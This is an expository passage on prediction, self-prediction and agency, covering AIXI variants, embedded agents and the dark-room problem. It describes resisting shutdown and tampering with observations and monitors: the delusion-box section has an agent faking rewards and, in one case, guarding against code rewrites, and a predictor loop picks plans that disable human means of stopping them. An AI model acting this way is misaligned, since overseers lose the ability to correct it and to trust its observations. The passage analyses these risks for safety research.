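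The AUC measures *discrimination*, how well a model separates the two outcomes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example, the model's AUC rises because patients with poor forecasts now do even worse. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was a success.

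A hospital might also make the opposite mistake and respond to a fall in AUC by withdrawing a model that is preventing heart attacks. Suppose a model correctly separates patients into two equal groups, one with a 30% risk of a heart attack and the other with a 10% risk. Doctors give the high-risk group a drug that reduces their risk to 12%. The overall heart attack rate falls from 20% to 11%, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.53 because the two groups now have nearly the same risk.

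Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means when the old policy was to treat everyone or no one and the model sorts patients into two groups.

| Who receives treatment under the model | Old policy | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good forecasts | treat everyone | harm | benefit |
| Patients with good forecasts | treat no one | benefit | harm |
| Patients with poor forecasts | treat everyone | benefit | harm |
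| Patients with poor forecasts | treat no one | harm | benefit |

The table omits the model's accuracy on past data because that accuracy has no bearing on whether the new policy helps. The results assume that nothing else about the patients changes. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, the AUC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

"Accurate" in the paper's title refers to discrimination. Calibration changes in the example, since the model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 50% chance of survival but only 30% survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for choosing treatments. A model can stay calibrated only if each group's treatment stays the same or has no effect. A loss of calibration therefore means that the model has changed something, but the change may be for better or worse.

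They recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares the patients' outcomes. They also recommend models that predict what would happen under each treatment. To decide on radiotherapy, the hospital needed forecasts for every patient both with and without treatment, but its model only gave the forecast with treatment.

Refusing to treat patients can also prevent anyone from learning that a forecast is out of date. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital withholds ECMO from anyone with a predicted survival below 10%, and this rule excludes people who have had a stem-cell transplant. Their survival may then fall further. If the technology improves, the hospital may not notice, because nobody in this group receives it. The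 system that never pulled the slot machine's second arm had the same problem.

### Probabilities for one's own choice

Philosophers disagree about whether a person can assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that they cannot. Levi called this thesis "deliberation crowds out prediction".

One argument for it comes from betting. On a common view, to believe that something is 60% likely is to be willing to pay up to $6 for a bet that returns $10 if it happens. Suppose Ann is deciding between tea and coffee, and someone offers her this bet, at $6, on her choosing coffee. She can make sure of winning by choosing coffee. Whether she accepts depends on whether a $4 profit would make up for going without tea, so the price she would pay does not measure how likely she thinks she is to choose coffee. A second argument is that probabilities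 for one's own choices would be useless in making them. Ann needs to compare how good each drink would be if she had it, and she can do that without knowing how likely she is to have it.

James Joyce replied that the betting argument measures belief in a flawed way. He agreed that beliefs about one's own choice do nothing to justify the choice, but held that any plausible account of agency needs them. Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), rebuts arguments from agency, betting and decision theory for the thesis, and suggests several uses for probabilities for one's own choices. In Katia Vavova's summary, Hájek finds that the thesis conflicts with mainstream epistemology and has absurd consequences.

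Part of the disagreement is about what the thesis is. Wlodek Rabinowicz distinguished a strong version, in which a person assigns no probabilities to the options, from a weak one, which rules out only probabilities of 0 and 1. In his reply, *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi defends the thesis but rejects even Rabinowicz's wording of the weak version as too strong. Liu and Price (2018) argue that one of Joyce's own principles amounts to the thesis he rejects. They attribute what is right in both to the way people know their own minds. If someone asks Ann whether she will have coffee, she normally answers by considering whether to have it, not by looking for evidence about her habits.

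*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes the weaker claim that we cannot always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent and the situation. For example, if someone reads each prediction of their choice and does the opposite, no definite prediction they see can be right, just as no stable forecast existed for the road.

The thesis concerns only the present choice, so it allows an agent to predict its later ones. For example, a person who expects to eat any cake in the house can reasonably decide not to buy one. The theories below differ in how they treat predictions of present and later actions. AIXI assigns no probabilities to its actions, Self-AIXI uses predictions of its later actions, and joint AIXI learns from how well its hypotheses predicted each action.

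### AIXI as an outsider

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game. In the theory, nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. But a robot's policy runs on a computer that a fall could damage.

AIXI also cannot represent a world that contains another AIXI, so if two AIXIs play a game, neither has the other among its hypotheses. Its mixture covers only environments whose probabilities a program can compute or at least approximate from below, and AIXI's own behaviour is harder to compute than any of these.

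The convergence theorems for mixtures require a *grain of truth*: the process generating the history must be among the hypotheses, with positive weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why this requirement is hard to satisfy when systems predict each other. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, for example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives the reward of the player whose choice is on the left.

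| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does, yet both do better if both cooperate.

Suppose the players know they will play ten rounds, and each expects the other to follow a simple strategy, most likely tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, when the opponent can no longer retaliate. That reply isn't tit for tat, so each player's list of possible strategies may not include the one the other actually uses. If the players add this new strategy and expect it, the best reply is to defect in the ninth round too, and that strategy is also missing. The list has to be large enough to include the best replies to the strategies on it.

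Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if players have a grain of truth and each maximises expected reward under their beliefs, play in a repeated game approaches a *Nash equilibrium*. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best reply to the others' policies.

### Joint AIXI

Joint AIXI is the most direct way to put a system into its own world model. Wyeth and Hutter use this name for the version from the previous section whose mixture predicts both actions and observations. Hypotheses in the mixture gain weight when they predict the system's actions well.

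Two hypotheses illustrate the danger. Suppose each observation simply repeats the system's last action. Hypothesis A predicts every observation with certainty but gives each actual action a probability of only 0.5. Hypothesis B gives each actual action a probability of 0.9 and each actual observation 0.7. At every step, A therefore gives the action and observation together a probability of 0.5, and B gives them 0.63. After 20 steps, B's weight relative to A has grown about a hundredfold, although B predicts the observations less well. In AIXI's mixture only the observations count, so B's relative weight would fall to less than a thousandth of its starting value.

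A universal mixture also contains a hypothesis that combines B's forecasts of the actions with A's forecasts of the observations, so the failure described in the previous section can occur only if no program can compute the sequence of actions. The proof adapts a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about binary sequences in which every second digit repeats the one before. For some of these sequences, the probability the universal mixture gives to the repeated digits doesn't converge to 1.

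The remedy, rescaling, shows what goes wrong. It divides each of the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol by their sum, which is less than 1 because some programs stop producing output:

$$\hat\xi(x \mid h) \;=\; \frac{\xi(x \mid h)}{\sum_{x'} \xi(x' \mid h)} .$$

Since this change is enough to make the forecasts converge in every deterministic environment, the mixture must already have assigned almost no probability to the wrong observation. Its error was to keep reserving probability for no further observation coming. If it reserves 10% for this on infinitely many steps, the probability it assigns to the whole series of correct observations falls below 1% after 44 such steps and continues towards zero.

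Joint AIXI picks actions by maximising expected reward. The resulting policy is not among its hypotheses, so its mixture has no grain of truth about the system's own behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter therefore have no useful guarantee about the actions, and treat each one as if an adversary had chosen it.

They also mention another mixture that avoids the failure. It turns each joint hypothesis into an environment and then averages the environments, so a hypothesis's weight depends only on how accurately it predicts observations. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every sequence of observations at least as much probability as either AIXI's mixture or joint AIXI's does. Some of its hypotheses still use the action as evidence when predicting the next observation.

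### Reflective oracles and Self-AIXI

*Reflective oracles* supply the missing grain of truth. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. Questions about programs that use an ordinary oracle require a stronger oracle, which leads to an endless hierarchy. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved that a single oracle can answer questions about programs that use that same oracle. Each question is whether a given program prints 1 with a probability above a given threshold.

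A reflective oracle can answer without contradiction even when a program queries it about itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. Suppose the program queries whether its own chance of printing 1 is above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes or always answering no would be wrong, but the definition permits the oracle to answer at random when the probability equals the threshold. The oracle therefore answers yes or no with equal probability, and the program prints 1 exactly half the time.

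A system can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Suppose their expected values, on a scale from 0 to 1, are V₁ and V₂. It asks about a program that prints 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 (V_1 - V_2) ,$$

using a threshold of one half. The answer identifies the better action, and it may be random if the two are equally good. The system is then itself a program with access to the oracle, so a mixture over all such programs includes worlds that contain the system. This version of AIXI is known as reflective AIXI. Two reflective AIXIs can each have the other among their hypotheses.

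Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that some reflective oracles are *limit computable*, meaning a program's provisional answers eventually settle on the right ones. Exact AIXI with an infinite horizon is not even limit computable. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent approach that other researchers may have underrated. They see its main weakness as its assumption of unlimited computation, which makes it unclear how the theory would apply to a system that improves itself.

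*Self-AIXI*, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses self-prediction to avoid a long search. AIXI looks for the best action at every future step. Self-AIXI keeps one mixture over environments, ξ, and a separate mixture over policies, ζ, which predicts its own later actions. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward on the assumption that it will afterwards behave as ζ predicts:

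$$a_t = \arg\max_{a} \; Q_{\xi,\zeta}(h, a) .$$

Because the history records the system's own improved choices, ζ can learn to expect further improvements.

The earlier two-door example shows why the self-prediction has to be good. A reward of 1 is behind one door, and looking first reduces the total by 0.1. If the system expects to open a door at random after looking, it values looking at 0.4 and opening a door at once at 0.5, so it doesn't look. If it correctly expects to use what it sees, it values looking at 0.9. Looking is the better choice if the system gives itself more than a 60% chance of opening the right door after looking.

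Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's under certain assumptions, including that ζ covers Self-AIXI's own policy. They did not prove that a suitable class of policies exists. Wyeth and colleagues, and independently Meulemans and colleagues, later constructed such a class using reflective oracles. But because Self-AIXI keeps its policy and its environment in separate mixtures, its choices are not evidence about anyone else.

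### Cooperation between copies

Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation. Each of their agents assigns weights to whole *universes*, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent updates these weights by Bayes' rule after every action and every observation. It chooses the policy with the highest expected reward, conditioning on its actions as in action-evidential decision theory.

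This can lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an agent gives probability s to universes in which the other player always makes the same choice as the agent. In the rest, the other cooperates with some probability c regardless of what the agent does. If both kinds of universe predict the agent's own choice equally well, the expected rewards are

$$\text{cooperate: } 3s + 3c(1-s) , \qquad \text{defect: } s + (1+3c)(1-s) .$$

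The difference is 3s − 1, so the agent cooperates if s is above one third. An exact copy that knows it is facing a copy has s = 1 and cooperates. An agent following causal decision theory would defect even then, because its choice cannot change what the other agent does. Earlier proposals for cooperation between similar programs usually let each program read the other's source code or gave it a score for their similarity. In this theory, agents can infer their similarity from what they observe.

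The preference for short programs gives universes where the other player is a copy some weight before any evidence. Describing two unrelated players takes a program for each, while describing two copies takes one program and a few bits to say that the other player runs it too. If this takes five bits, then ignoring other differences, universes with a copy start with at least about 1/33 of the weight, however long the program is. Five matching choices in a row would raise 1/33 to one half if the alternative is a player who matches half the time. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that under a universal prior over universes, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

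The evidence may be ambiguous, though. If two players have both defected in every round, the record fits both a pair of copies and an opponent who would defect whatever the agent does. Whether the agent tries cooperating then depends on its starting weights.

Meulemans and colleagues' main result about behaviour allows for such errors. If the agents have a grain of truth, their play converges, up to a small margin, to what the paper calls a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best reply to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about its similarity to others. These beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never takes. Under further conditions, play approaches an *embedded equilibrium*, in which the agents respond to their actual similarities. The theorem does not guarantee cooperation in either case.

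Conditioning on one's own actions also brings back the question of whether an agent may be certain of its choice, because the probability of an observation given an action is undefined if the action has probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore assume a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the mixture gives every possible history a positive probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to satisfy this assumption.

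That assumption prevents division by zero, but an agent can still misjudge an action it thinks it is unlikely to take. Suppose the left door is worth 1 and the right door 0.5. An agent gives 99% probability to a universe in which it works properly and always goes right, and 1% to one in which it is damaged, picks a door at random and earns nothing. Only the damaged agent ever goes left, so the expected reward is zero conditional on going left and just under 0.5 conditional on going right. The agent therefore goes right, as it predicted. It does in fact work properly, so its beliefs contain a grain of truth, but no later observation will correct its estimate for the left door. Like the forecast that ruined the bank, its prediction about itself is accurate because the agent acts on it.

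A grain of truth protects an agent from lasting self-delusion of the kind Ortega and colleagues describe. Their model treated its own random choice of a box as evidence that the prize was there, because it had learned only from experts who knew where the prize was. If its hypotheses had included a universe in which the chooser knows nothing, finding a frog instead of the prize half the time would have shifted the weight to that universe.

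Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to whole universes to obtain a grain of truth for agents that predict themselves. They also define an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, which is a universal predictor that programs among its own hypotheses can consult. They prove that it exists, but these agents remain idealised. No program can predict accurately in every computable universe. For any computable predictor, one can write another program that runs the predictor at each step and outputs whichever of two observations the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor's log loss is then at least one bit at every step.

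Meulemans and colleagues offer their agents as a theoretical model of current AI agents, whose language models also predict actions and observations in one sequence. They condition on actions partly because such models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for interventions. The convergence theorem would apply to a real agent only if its model gave some weight to the universe the agent is in, including the agent's own behaviour after training.

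## Which outcomes to aim for, and how to recognise them in observations

A farmer and a bride may agree that there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, even though the farmer wants rain and the bride wants sun. Better forecasts would not change what they want. The seventh condition of the argument from prediction to action is that a system can rank outcomes and recognise them in its observations. Accurate probabilities alone do not give it either ability.

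### Prediction and steering

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into *prediction* and *steering* (bringing about some outcomes rather than others). They defend this division in an online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*. They argue that two systems that are very good at prediction will make similar predictions, but two that are very good at steering may pursue opposite outcomes, like skilled generals on opposite sides of a war.

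Suppose a trainer rewards a predictor in proportion to the probability it gave to the actual outcome. For an event with an 80% chance, an honest forecast earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while a forecast of 100% earns 0.8, so the predictor learns to exaggerate. (The supplement gives 0.64 for the honest forecast because it omits the second term.) Log loss removes this incentive. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is the only score that does so and also gives the same total whether the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground count as one question or two.

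They conclude that there is roughly one good way to score predictions, but their argument needs only a weaker claim. Every proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to the true probabilities, so predictors trained with any of these rules approach the same forecasts as they approach perfection.

This convergence has limits. Two systems with the same history can forever predict different results for an action that neither takes. When a forecast affects the outcome, two different forecasts can both be accurate. Systems with different goals also take different actions, so they collect different data.

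Goals have no comparable score. Suppose Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob has the opposite taste. Getting a pineapple pizza is then a failure for Alice and a success for Bob. We have to know what each of them wants to judge how well they steer.

Yudkowsky and Soares support this with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. In their summary, anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by probabilities and a utility function. Inefficient here roughly means spending resources for nothing or passing up free ones. Their example is a fox that leaps for some grapes, fails, and decides they are sour. If it then refuses to pay a rabbit a tiny fee to fetch them, it has been inefficient, because it should have paid if it wanted the grapes and should not have jumped if it didn't.

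The theorem is narrower than this summary because it concerns only choices between lotteries with known probabilities. Suppose a person can compare any two lotteries and never ranks them in a circle. Suppose also that small enough changes in probability never reverse a strict preference, and that mixing the same third lottery into two others does not change which one the person prefers. The person then chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

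Since the theorem takes the probabilities as given, it does not show that an efficient agent has beliefs of its own. Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from choices in 1954, but he had to assume that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world. Without such an assumption, choices may not reveal an agent's beliefs separately from its preferences. For example, someone who gives rain a 30% chance and loses 4 by getting wet has an expected loss of 1.2 without an umbrella, as does someone who gives rain a 60% chance and loses 2. Both will carry an umbrella if they lose less than 1.2 by carrying it.

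The theorem also rules out very little if an outcome can be an entire history. Any behaviour then maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to the histories the behaviour produces and 0 to all others. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in a footnote, where they claim only that no "simple, time-independent" utility function represents the fox's behaviour.

Still, the theorem does not favour one ranking of outcomes over another, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on this. The theorem does not determine which goals a particular training method will produce, so they also claim that developers have no simple, ungameable score for whether an AI is steering towards the outcomes they want. More computing power and data can therefore correct a system's predictions without correcting its goal.

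They also say that predicting and steering overlap. Predicting the physical world may require new theories, and testing those theories requires experiments. A researcher who finds halfway through an experiment that the apparatus needs stronger magnets has to change the plan. Even choosing what to think about next is a form of steering. A system that predicts extremely well may therefore have learned to plan, even if its developers wanted only predictions.

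### Accuracy as the goal

Prediction accuracy can be scored objectively, but making it a system's goal does not remove the need to choose which outcomes to aim for. A system that only observes can reduce its log loss only by forecasting better, whereas one that acts can also make its observations easier to forecast, for example by staring at a blank wall.

Neuroscientists and philosophers call a version of this difficulty the *dark-room problem*. It concerns the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things perceive and act to minimise *surprise*, which is the log loss of their sensory input under their own model of the world. (*Free energy* is an upper bound on surprise that is easier to calculate.) A dark, silent room provides the most predictable input, yet most animals do not look for one and stay there.

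*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the problem as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the model as well as the input. An animal whose model predicts a rich, changing environment will find a dark room surprising and leave. Evolution has given animals that live in caves models that predict those surroundings. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives further examples of built-in expectations, such as an aversion to dehydration or low blood sugar.

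To see how the reply works, suppose an animal's model gives a 99% chance of being well fed at any moment. Outdoors, the animal expects one of eight equally likely views, so the surprise is 3 bits for the view and 0.01 bits for being fed. In the dark room the view adds no surprise, but once the animal is hungry, its hunger adds 6.6 bits, so it is more surprised there than outdoors.

But the 99% is a preference in the form of a probability. During a famine, an accurate predictor would learn to expect hunger, and hunger would stop being surprising. To keep the animal looking for food, the expectation must stay high even when the evidence contradicts it. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* supports this reading. In its analysis, minimising free energy leads to an accurate model when the agent has no built-in preferences, and to a mixture of accuracy and preferred outcomes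 when it has them.

Information theorist Christopher Thornton objects that the principle is compatible with almost any behaviour. He imagines four camera robots filming a football match, all of which minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's outline. For another, blobs are unsurprising, so it does nothing. For a third, areas without texture are surprising, so it moves away until it finds a tartan flag. The last identifies the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

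Friston answers that in any given environment one model has the lowest average surprise, and that selection favours it. The philosopher Andy Clark doubts this, because a wood supports many kinds of animal and it is unclear what would make one of them the best. He also points out that comparing them requires specifying a niche and a period over which to average surprise. Either way, Friston's answer relies on evolution to supply the expectations. It may help explain animals' goals, but someone designing a machine still has to choose its expectations, and with them its goal.

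After Sun and Firestone renewed the dark-room objection, Seth, Millidge and colleagues replied in *Curious Inferences* (2020) that an agent that minimises prediction error over the long term will explore. Exploration can reduce later errors, but an agent would have no later errors to reduce if it could stay in the dark room forever and did not expect to be anywhere else.

### The delusion box

An agent that can alter its own observations may not need to find a dark room. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) represent this ability by a *delusion box* between the agent and the rest of the environment. At each step, the agent sends an action to the environment and a program to the box. The box applies the program to the environment's output and gives the agent the result. The initial program leaves this output unchanged.

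In AIXI, the reward is part of the observation, so a reward-maximising agent can have the box show a reward of 1 at every step. Let p be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it does not use it. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most pr̄ + (1 − p), even if the agent would get perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

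$$p \;>\; \frac{1}{2-\bar r} .$$

If honest work earns an average of 0.5, the agent switches to the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, the agent switches by the time it is 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this confident. AIXI may stop exploring before it does, but its designers could hardly rely on that to keep it from switching.

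Replacing the reward with a goal does not help if the agent recognises the goal by its observations. In Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose using the box to produce the observations that indicate success takes three steps, and actually reaching the goal takes ten. The agent will use the box if it thinks the box exists with probability above 1/128.

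An agent whose utility counts correct predictions also uses the box, because it can make the box show a predictable sequence. It may start doing so long before its model of the world is accurate, since learning that the environment contains a box takes fewer mistakes than learning the entire environment.

Ring and Orseau expect only a *knowledge-seeking agent* to avoid using the box constantly. This agent prefers histories that were improbable under its starting weights, since these rule out the most hypotheses. A box that shows only what the agent programmed it to show rules out very little. However, each toss of a fair coin also halves the probability of the history, so by this measure an agent could keep gaining knowledge forever by watching coin tosses.

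A reward-maximising agent that uses the box can still be dangerous. It needs to change only its reward, so it can keep observing everything else. Ring and Orseau consider a case in which the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Since the box already provides the maximum reward, the agent can gain only by preventing this, and in the simplified case they analyse, its best policy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive. The prediction-seeking agent must replace all its observations, so it has to choose between perfect predictions and watching for threats. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than complete proofs.

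### Utility over the modelled world

People often care about things they are not observing. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard describes being content about his dogs while they are out of sight, because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He cares about the dogs themselves, so deceiving himself about them would not give him what he wants. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard proposes that an AI should likewise learn a model of its environment and calculate utility from the state of the modelled world.

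Let q be the most probable model given the history h, and let z be a possible history of the model's internal states. The utility is then

$$u(h) \;=\; \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z) .$$

The agent's observations still matter as evidence about z. In one of Hibbard's examples, a variable s is either true or false. It takes a new random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent observes s unless it uses a delusion box, and it earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value of s. Without the box, it can be certain of the next value on three steps out of four and is right half the time on the remaining step, so it earns 0.875 per step on average. If it always uses the box, it loses track of s and can only guess at random.

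| What the guess has to match | Average without the box | Average with the box |
|---|---|---|
| The observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| The modelled variable s | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Hibbard calculates the second row, and the first row follows from the same set-up. If the guess only has to match the observation, the agent can make the box show whatever it guessed.

Hibbard demonstrates this protection with two examples but does not prove it in general. It depends on the agent's need for new information, so an agent that already has an accurate model of a deterministic environment no longer has this reason to keep observing. He does prove that, under certain conditions, an agent will not rewrite its utility function to enjoy the box, because it would judge the rewrite by its present utility function, under which the rewrite gains nothing. One condition is that nothing else can read or change the agent's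 program.

Finding the valued thing in the learned model is harder. The designer has to define the utility before the agent has learned its model, so the definition can only describe what to look for. Hibbard's example of a utility is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The designer might identify John Smith by his name, address and photographs, and the agent would have to find the part of its model that fits this description. It may find no match, or several. A model like MuZero's, which learns only what affects rewards and moves, may not represent John Smith.

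A wrong match can recreate the delusion box problem. Suppose a hospital monitor has always shown John Smith's condition correctly. The agent's model may contain one variable for his health and another for the monitor's display, and both fit every example the designer provided. If the utility depends on the display, the agent gains by tampering with the monitor. More accurate prediction does not settle which variable the designer meant, because the agent may predict both perfectly, including how they will differ once it tampers.

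The model also has to be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

### Which utilities a universal agent can have

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI from rewards to a wide class of utility functions over histories of actions and observations. They want designers to be able to specify the agent's goals, partly because a reward-maximising AIXI would arguably seek power whatever rewards people gave it.

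They require the utility to be *continuous*, which means roughly that events far enough in the future can change it only slightly, and prove that a best policy then exists. Without this condition, there may be none. Suppose an agent can collect a reward once, and collecting it at step t gives 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step always gives a larger reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so no policy is best.

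The designer also has to decide what a history is worth if it ends. AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1, and the designer can treat the missing probability as a chance of death or as ignorance about what happens next. This choice can reverse the agent's decision. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, a safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky one gives 2, but half the time the history ends before the reward arrives. The first reward has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on.

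Always taking the safe action is worth 1, and always taking the risky action is worth 2/3 if the agent earns nothing after a history ends. The agent could instead treat the missing probability as ignorance and assume the worst possible rewards. If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation still earns 1 at every step, so the risky policy is worth 4/3. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a chance of death, but they also do not claim that ignorance justifies assuming the worst.

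de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, identifies another limit. Under assumptions that he considers mostly plausible, a universal agent with an unbounded utility function cannot calculate an expected utility for any policy, because the figure is undefined. Intuitively, an extra bit halves a program's weight, but a few extra bits can multiply the utility it promises by far more than that. The sum over all programs then never settles.

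Wyeth and Hutter's conditions allow many different utility functions. Hibbard's proposal meets them because a discounted sum of bounded utilities is continuous. The aim of seeing a high reward on a screen also meets them, because Wyeth and Hutter define utility over observations and actions, not over the world that produces the observations.

### A predictor without goals

If goals are so hard to specify, developers might try to build a powerful predictor that has none. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called *Scientist AI*. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain data, and a second component that uses these theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it to check the actions of other AI systems.

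The first argument for it is that an agent's goals can be dangerous. Staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so a capable agent may pursue both even if its developers gave it a harmless goal. Bengio and colleagues argue that current training can also produce unintended goals, because a language model that imitates human text may imitate human drives, and because reinforcement learning rewards a model for the effects of its outputs. By contrast, a model can explain why people deceive one another without having a goal of deceiving anyone.

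*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea mathematically. The predictor should approximate the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives from a fixed dataset and a prior. Its training must be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that developers never select or adjust the predictor according to what happens after it gives an answer. Training would then not reward a forecast of a bank run for having caused one. The 2025 paper also suggests asking for forecasts of an imagined world in which the predictor does not exist or has no influence.

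The training data would distinguish claims from facts. If a company describes its product as safe, the dataset records that the company made this claim. According to *AI Safety* (2026), the predictor separately uses all the evidence to estimate whether the product really is safe. The data would also distinguish "the monitor shows that John Smith is healthy" from "John Smith is healthy". However, Bengio and colleagues specify what sorting claims from facts should achieve without providing a complete method for doing it, so the problem of attaching a description to the right part of a model remains.

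Their safety argument is that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare among possible predictors, and nothing in training rewards them. Suppose causing a disaster required 50 particular wrong answers, each with an independent one-in-ten chance. The probability of all 50 occurring together would be 1 in 10⁵⁰. But a single flaw in a neural network can produce many related errors, so the wrong answers may be far from independent. The theorem that bounds the risk assumes that dangerous predictors are sparse, and much of the argument depends on whether this is true in real training.

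The proposal must also address Yudkowsky and Soares's point that good prediction takes planning. Bengio and colleagues include an *Explainer*, which selects intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, for the predictor to evaluate. Its training does not reward effects on the outside world. They also argue that one can use probabilistic predictions to design experiments, without a reinforcement learning agent. Someone still has to run the experiments and feed in the results, and if a program does this automatically, the predictor and the program together form a system that acts on the world.

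### A loop that turns a predictor into an agent

A short program is enough to turn a predictor into an agent. For each available action, the program uses the predictor to estimate the probability of reaching a certain goal if it takes that action. It takes the action that gives the highest probability, adds the resulting observation to the history, and repeats the process. This is a simple version of AIXI's design, with a trained predictor in place of the universal mixture. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that someone could do this by asking the system how to achieve a goal and continuously feeding it the observations that follow each action. They also state in a later paper that its guarantees do not prevent people from using the predictor as part of an agent.

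An honest predictor does not make such a loop safe. Suppose people would stop a plan one time in five. A version of the plan that first disables their means of stopping it may be more likely to succeed. If so, the predictor would correctly give that version a higher probability of success, and the loop would choose it. The complete system then behaves like an agent that resists interference, even though the predictor has no preference for the plan to succeed.

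Bengio and colleagues propose writing any goal in ordinary code that people can inspect, and having the predictor check each action for harm. The check compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does not, and blocks the action if the ratio is too high. *AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the chance of a serious failure is 0.1% if the agent does nothing, 4% if it installs the patch everywhere, and 0.2% if it tries the patch on one machine first. Installing the patch everywhere multiplies the odds of failure by about 42, while the trial only doubles them. A limit of 3, for example, would block the full installation and allow the trial.

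This arrangement makes the goal visible, an advantage over a goal a neural network picked up during training. But the check works only if its description of harm covers what matters and the predictor estimates that harm correctly. Someone who controls the predictor can also write a loop without the check. Bengio and colleagues do not claim that the predictor's design prevents this, and they call for technical safeguards, security around the system and legal restrictions on its use.

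## Whether good decisions require good predictions

A person who carries an umbrella every day stays dry without needing a forecast. If getting wet is bad enough, this is the best policy, so deciding well about umbrellas does not show that someone can predict the weather. Good decisions therefore plausibly require good predictions only in the sense that a system must be able to predict what its actions will do in order to do well at a wide range of tasks.

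### The good regulator and the robot without a model

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the theorem proves a much weaker result than the one in its title. The theorem concerns a regulator that minimises the *entropy* of its environment, which is the average log loss of a perfect forecast. Under several strong assumptions, such a regulator must respond to each state in a fixed way rather than at random. Conant and Ashby interpret this fixed response as a model of the system.

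But the response may be the same in every state. If a guard keeps a gate locked no matter who arrives, the number of people inside stays constant, and nobody could learn anything about the visitors from the guard's actions.

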